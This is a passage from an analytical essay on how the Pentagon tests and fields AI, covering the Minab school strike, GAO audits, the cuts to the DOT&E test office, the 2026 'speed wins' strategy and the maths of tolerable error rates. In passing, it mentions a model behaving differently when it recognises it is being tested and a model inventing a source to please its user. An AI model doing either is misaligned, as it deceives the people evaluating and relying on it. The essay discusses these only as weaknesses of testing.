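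Such a check would probably have flagged the building. The school had been online for years, and its play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. A model would not have needed to be very capable to find it, but someone would have had to instruct it to look.

False alarms would be manageable too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are really civilian, and a check flags 9 of them along with 10 per cent of the other 990. That makes 108 flags, of which one in twelve is correct. At half an hour per flag, six analysts could review them all in nine hours. This is little work, and the attackers could schedule it before the war because they choose when the war starts.

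An analyst noticed the change in 2019, and software alerts later showed that the intelligence was old, so another detection would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

A map check does have one advantage over an alert about the age of the data, which is that a warning of a possible school at the site is more specific and much harder to dismiss. If most entries in the database are old, most will carry the age alert, and rechecking 1,000 targets at half an hour each takes 500 hours. A commander in a hurry then has an obvious reason to bypass the alert. The number of Iranian targets that carried it is not public, but in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

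An enemy could exploit the check by listing a missile depot as a school. Officers might also distrust the label, particularly after Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was firing missiles from schools. So the software couldn't delete every flagged target, and someone would have to examine recent pictures and decide.

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. Neither the company nor the Pentagon seems to have published how often it finds real errors. If a commander can still approve a flagged target with one click, the new flag may be ignored as the old alerts were. A stricter version would keep a building off the strike list until a named person had looked at a recent image of it. This would take some time, but a building, unlike a mobile missile launcher, will still be there the next day.

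## Testing before fielding and the argument for moving faster

Before American troops get a major new weapon, its manufacturer and the office buying it check whether it meets its specification. A test agency in the armed service that ordered the weapon then has ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, approves the test plan and reports the results to Congress. The law doesn't allow full production until DOT&E has reported.

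AI software is often fielded outside major weapon programmes. A commercial language model, for example, can reach more than a million users through GenAI.mil. The department's own policies mostly determine whether anyone must first show that the model works, and a defense secretary can change those policies.

### The ethical principles and the plan for applying them

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, requiring it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable in both office work and combat. According to the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, reliable AI has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. People can disengage or switch off governable AI if it behaves in ways they didn't intend.

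Staff use GenAI.mil, a chatbot, for whatever tasks come up, so it lacks the well-defined use that a launcher detector has. On a strict reading, it could therefore never satisfy the reliability principle. Officials could satisfy the principle for particular tasks, such as summarising maintenance records, if they tested the chatbot on those tasks and told staff which ones the tests covered.

In June 2022 the department published a 47-page plan for applying the principles, under the name Responsible AI. It contained 64 "lines of effort", or assigned pieces of work. For example, each armed service and agency had a year to report how its AI systems could fail and how it was reducing the risks, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) would write the guidance, but the services and agencies would do much of the work, with people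 and money they had to find themselves.

The plan treated safety and speed as compatible. As GAO describes it, Responsible AI would speed up adoption because people hesitate to use systems they have no reason to trust. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre in 2020, believed that the first nation to master AI would prevail on future battlefields. He also believed that the nation that succeeded in applying AI principles would lead in AI for many years.

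### The October 2026 audit

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) gives the main figures from GAO's audit of 14 October 2026. As of April, nearly four years after the plan came out, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were incomplete. The CDAO had authority to fill ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an ethicist, but had filled only three by February. Its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised.

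The council in which the services and agencies coordinate this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. During that time the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the plan, and the Air Force struggled to find out what others were doing while it set up its own oversight. The council has met since, but it still has no charter defining roles and how often it meets, and GAO warned that its meetings could lapse again.

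The present push for speed does not explain all of this. The council stopped meeting before the second Trump administration took office, and officials said they were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. The count of unfinished work is also a crude measure. Naming a person to lead Responsible AI in each service, one of the first lines of effort the department completed, was presumably much easier than building test tools.

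GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI use each. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified the operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Marine Corps complained that the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks, where the riskiest uses tend to be. The Air Force said it could see too little of the data and algorithms behind suppliers' models.

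Ten cases out of at least 378 can't show how common these problems are, as GAO cautions, and the answers date from the summer of 2025. But the answers came from the offices responsible for the systems, and those offices should know whether anyone is monitoring the systems.

The department agreed to write a charter for the council and to deal with the staffing problem. It has been slow to keep similar promises. GAO had earlier recommended that it set a timeline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce. In 2024 the department planned to assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish. GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

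### The test office after the 2025 cuts

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over badly tested weapons. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, give the M16 rifle as an example in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The M16 is a useful precedent for AI because much of the trouble came from a change made after the early tests. The Army switched to a different gunpowder, which left more residue and made the rifle fire faster. It sent what was in effect a new, inadequately tested version to Vietnam without enough cleaning kits, and many rifles jammed in combat.

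In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, which he expected to save $300 million a year. In the order, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he said the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops.

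The number of posts later recovered to 45. Meanwhile, the office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). That is about two programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four after them. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completing testing or being cancelled. But the remaining staff told GAO they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both.

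Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that one of the two directorates DOT&E closed dealt with emerging technologies, though a new unit for cyber testing grew faster than most of the office. The article also reports that in February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying weapons, although Congress had given it $10.6 million to oversee more of them. DOT&E staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid realistic testing.

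GAO concluded that the cuts had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". It reported no case of this happening, but that is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because fewer people are now looking for such cases.

By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, so outsiders lost a source of findings like its criticism of Patriot training in 2013. Members of Congress demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

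Hegseth was right that the testing system needed reform. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for changing the department's test policies. It wanted testers to help plan a purchase from the start, test repeatedly as a design develops instead of mostly at the end, and hear from users throughout. The department accepted seven recommendations in full and five in part. Warren and Norcross wrote in August that it hadn't yet carried out any of them. Under these reforms, testers would find faults earlier, when they cost less to fix, but would have more work to do in the early years of a programme.

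### What the White House ordered

The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It gave officials until 3 September to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, and until 3 October to produce standard methods for testing AI used in national security and a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices. It also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject and its accompanying guidance.

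None of these three documents seems to be public as of early December. Officials may still have met the deadlines, because the test methods go to the White House for review before publication and parts may stay classified. Meanwhile, a small contractor has no public standard showing which tests its software must pass.

The same 3 October deadline applied to new purchasing procedures for the "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. Agencies were therefore working out how to get models faster while other officials were still working out how to test them. If the purchasing rules are finished first, any model acquired before the test methods are ready will either be tested locally or go untested.

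### Why a single test isn't enough for models that keep changing

Suppose a full test of a language model takes four months and the supplier releases a new version every two months. By the time the testers report, troops are already using the third version, but the results describe the first. Testing every version this way would require several teams working at once, and each report would still arrive after the version it covers had been replaced.

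Even without updates, test results can become outdated, because people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model and the documents they put into it change with events. A model that summarised peacetime exercise reports well may do badly with hurried messages from a war. CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), a one-page guide that predates ChatGPT, called testing under all operating conditions impossible and concluded that testing must continue after fielding.

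Continuous benchmarking is a way to do this. It could work as follows:

1. Experts collect tasks from real work, with the right answers, and keep them secret from suppliers.
2. When a new version arrives, software runs it on all the tasks and compares the results with the old version's.
3. If the new version passes, some users get it first, while the old one stays available.
4. Reviewers check a random sample of what the model produces in real use, and add its mistakes to the collection of tasks.
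5. If errors rise above a set limit, the office goes back to the old version.

The old and new versions of a system have to be compared task by task. Suppose the old version gets 50 of 1,000 tasks wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, but 25 of those 40 are tasks the old version got right. If those 25 all involve converting map coordinates, an artillery unit should keep the old version even though most offices should switch.

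The sample from real use has to be large enough to show a change. If a model's error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, a reviewer who checks 100 outputs a week will see about four errors instead of two. But four or more errors would turn up about one week in seven even if the rate had stayed at 2 per cent. In a sample of 1,000, errors would rise from about 20 to about 40, and chance alone is very unlikely to cause a rise that large.

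Benchmarks have their own weaknesses. If the tasks leak into a model's training data, its score rises even though its work hasn't improved. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it's being tested. And a benchmark measures the model alone, so it can't show whether a tired officer will notice the model's mistakes. Checking real outputs helps with all three problems, but it requires people who know the subject, and an office with three of its ten posts filled can't supply many of them.

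Once such a collection exists, running a new model on it may take only hours. Much of the conflict between speed and testing therefore depends on whether anyone prepared the collection in advance. CSIS's survey of published benchmarks suggests that very little of this preparation has been done for defence work outside cyberattacks and biosecurity.

### The January 2026 strategy

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth, who signed it, ordered the CDAO to arrange for the latest models to reach the force within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to remove, along with data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set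 by law.

The board cannot waive DOT&E's legal duties or the law of war. But read literally, the strategy lets it waive parts of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, the 2020 ethical principles and the Responsible AI plan, because all three are department policy. The department doesn't seem to have published a list of what the board has waived, so the board's effect on testing is unknown.

Hegseth also changed what the department counts as success. The CDAO must measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions. Usage and mission impact will largely decide which projects get money. The strategy sets no measure of error rates. "Mission impact" could include errors, but funding projects based on usage could reward a popular tool that is often wrong.

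Hegseth's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment. AI researchers generally use the word for whether a model pursues the goals people intend, which would cover a model that invents a source to please its user but not a detector that fails in snow. Since he applied the same reasoning to testing in general, the claim can reasonably be read as covering both kinds of failure.

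Hegseth had made a similar argument about all weapons in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But acquisition risk can become operational risk. If the department buys a drone with a fault that a test would have found, the platoon that flies it is exposed to that fault.

Spelled out for AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Rivals are fielding military AI quickly.
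2. Delay costs lives or weakens deterrence.
3. Use in the field reveals faults sooner than tests do.
4. The military can correct those faults once it knows about them.

If all four hold, fielding an imperfect system now does less harm than waiting for a better one.

### Whether rivals and delays leave no time

Official documents say that rivals are moving fast but give few details. The White House memorandum describes competitors that use AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and GAO says that adversaries are investing heavily, but neither names a system. The war in Ukraine is better evidence for moving faster, because drones now carry out most strikes on both sides and a force that took years to approve each change to its drones would be fighting with obsolete ones.

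The strategy itself says that the United States leads its adversaries in putting AI to military use. A country with a lead has time to test its riskiest systems for some weeks, though it would be foolish to assume the lead will last. If rivals really are careless about oversight, some of the systems they field will fail, and their speed is a reason to worry only about the rest.

Strong historical evidence shows that delays in fielding equipment can kill troops. In February 2005 Marines in Iraq urgently asked for more than a thousand vehicles built to withstand mines and roadside bombs. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, made such vehicles the department's top purchasing priority only in May 2007. Roadside bombs were killing more American troops than any other weapon, and some of the troops they killed would have survived in the new vehicles.

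But that delay happened because officials hesitated to buy expensive vehicles for a war they expected to end soon. Testing didn't hold the vehicles up, because the department kept testing them while factories built them. Contracts, hiring and security approvals, which are on Hegseth's own list of blockers, can also each hold up a system for months. Cutting those delays would speed up fielding without giving up any evidence about whether the system works.

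Deterrence is harder to assess because nobody can observe the wars that AI prevented, so officials can claim that almost any system deters war. An enemy who believes that American AI works may decide not to attack. Fielding it early and visibly could encourage that belief, but a public failure could weaken it.

### What use in the field reveals, and what it hides

Troops find faults that testers never thought of, such as Maven's trouble in Ukraine with tanks that had lost their turrets. Field use can also reveal more than a test because the system is used so many more times. About half a million people use GenAI.mil almost every day. If each of them uses the portal once a day and a fault appears once in 100,000 uses, it will appear about five times a day. A test of 2,302 trials, enough to show 99.9 per cent reliability, would miss it about 98 per cent of the time.

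All this depends on somebody noticing the errors. A user can easily see that a chatbot has misspelled a general's name. An analyst who checks a launcher detector's alarms will see the false ones, but nobody sees the launchers it missed.

Feedback of this kind can make a system worse. In the earlier example, the detector found 95 of 100 launchers and raised 495 false alarms. Suppose analysts complain about the false alarms, and engineers respond by making the detector flag only objects with higher scores. False alarms fall to 99 and complaints drop by four-fifths, so everyone thinks the update was a success. But the detector now finds only 80 launchers, missing 20 instead of 5. Testers who had hidden known launchers in the images would have caught this.

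Some systems also get very little use before they are needed. The military can't learn from daily experience how an air-defence system performs against a mass missile attack if no such attack happens. An exercise can simulate one, but if it has known targets and the results are recorded, it is a test. If the military doesn't test these systems in peacetime, it will find out how well they work only during a war.

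Hegseth wants feedback "within days not years", which works for faults that show up that quickly. But the record behind the Minab strike had been out of date for about a decade, and daily use did not reveal the error to the people who chose targets.

### Which errors the military can correct

Engineers can correct software much faster than hardware. A rifle with a bad chamber has to go to a workshop, while a new version of a model can reach thousands of units overnight. The strategy's call for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt" relies on this speed. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven for rechecking the intelligence behind a target.

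That correction came too late for the people in the school. The premise that errors can be corrected applies to faults in the software, but not to all the harm those faults have already done. An update can prevent further deaths, but an error in a warning about a missile launch could start a war before anyone wrote a patch.

To correct faults, an organisation must also pass on what it learns. In a separate report, GAO noted that officials at the Defense Department and three other agencies said their policies did not require them to collect lessons learned from buying AI. The next office to buy a similar tool may therefore repeat an earlier buyer's mistakes. The 2022 plan was supposed to help by gathering failure reports in one place. A department that wants to rely on quick correction needs this part of Responsible AI more than a cautious department does.

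Each correction is also a change that can cause new faults, as the change in the M16's gunpowder did. If engineers push updates every week, users may never have a version long enough to learn its weaknesses. An operator who has learned to distrust a detector over snow will keep doing so after an update that makes it reliable over snow but unreliable in fog.

Users may also give up on a system before its developers can fix it. Army units in Afghanistan had so much trouble with the service's own intelligence software that some asked for Palantir's instead. Commanders also practically gave up on Patriot after the second shootdown in 2003. Fielding a system too early can therefore delay the use of a good technology by years, which was the original reason for expecting Responsible AI to speed up adoption.

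### Office software, intelligence triage and lethal targeting

How good a system must be before it is worth using depends on what it does. Let *b* be the benefit of each use when nothing goes wrong, *h* the harm done by an error that nobody catches, and *d* the share of errors that somebody does catch. Using the system does more good than harm, roughly, as long as its error rate is below

*p* = *b* / ((1 − *d*) × *h*)

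Suppose a tool that drafts routine memos saves 30 minutes per draft, an uncaught error takes five hours to fix, and readers catch 80 per cent of errors. The tool saves time overall if its error rate is below 30 / (0.2 × 300), or 50 per cent. An office would find out in a day or two whether its tool's error rate was higher than that, so it has little reason to wait for a long test.

AI can also help the department write the reports Congress requires, which grew from just over 500 in 2000 to more than 1,400 by 2020. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* recounts how Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon science official, told a short-staffed team to write one with GenAI.mil. The team came back a week later and called the result the best report it had written in five years, though it was judging its own work. If a figure turns out to be invented, the department can send Congress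 a correction, so the argument for speed is strong for such tools, as long as people read the drafts and agents can't spend money or delete files without approval.

Software that ranks intelligence reports is a harder case. Delaying it does harm, because analysts can't read everything and already miss important reports. The software is easy to update, and analysts can always go back to the old method. But the worst error is ranking an important report near the bottom of the list, and analysts are unlikely to notice that error because they won't have read the report. In the formula, *d* is close to zero and no one knows *p*.

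An agency could avoid this problem by running the new ranking alongside the old one for a few weeks. Analysts would still read the reports that the old method ranked highest, and would also read those that the two methods ranked very differently. They would learn how the new software behaves on real reports, including strange ones that no tester would have made up, without missing anything they would otherwise have read. The agency would get most of the claimed benefits of early fielding, though its analysts would have some extra reading to do.

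For targeting, suppose that striking faster saves an average of 0.01 lives per strike, that an uncaught mistake kills ten civilians, and that reviewers catch 80 per cent of mistakes. If all lives count equally, the break-even error rate is 0.01 / (0.2 × 10), or 0.5 per cent. Showing with 90 per cent confidence that the system's error rate is below this takes 460 trials without a failure. If reviewers are rushed and catch only 20 per cent of mistakes, the break-even rate falls to 0.125 per cent and the number of trials needed rises to 1,841.

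These numbers are invented, and a commander could defend different ones. If faster strikes each saved a tenth of a life on average, for example by destroying launchers that were about to fire, the limit would be ten times as high. People also choose wrong targets without AI. If staff using the old method got 2 per cent of targets wrong and new software would cut that to 1 per cent, more civilians would die with every month of delay, and the argument for moving faster would be as strong for targeting as for memos.

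But nobody can know that the software halves the error rate without measuring both rates. Hegseth's claim that one risk outweighs the other compares two quantities, and the department has published neither for targeting. Office workers can learn their software's error rate quickly and with little harm by using it. Learning the error rate of targeting software through use involves strikes on the wrong buildings, and those errors often come to light only if journalists or investigators reach the site.

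Targeting staff can also run new software alongside the old method, even in the middle of a campaign. The new model would propose targets from the live feeds, officers would keep choosing their own, and a separate team would check a sample of the cases where the two disagreed. The model would be tested on the same snow, decoys and outdated records as in combat, but no one would fire a missile based on its proposals. At a thousand targets a day, a few days could supply enough cases for a first estimate of the model's error rate, if the team had recent images and time to look at them.
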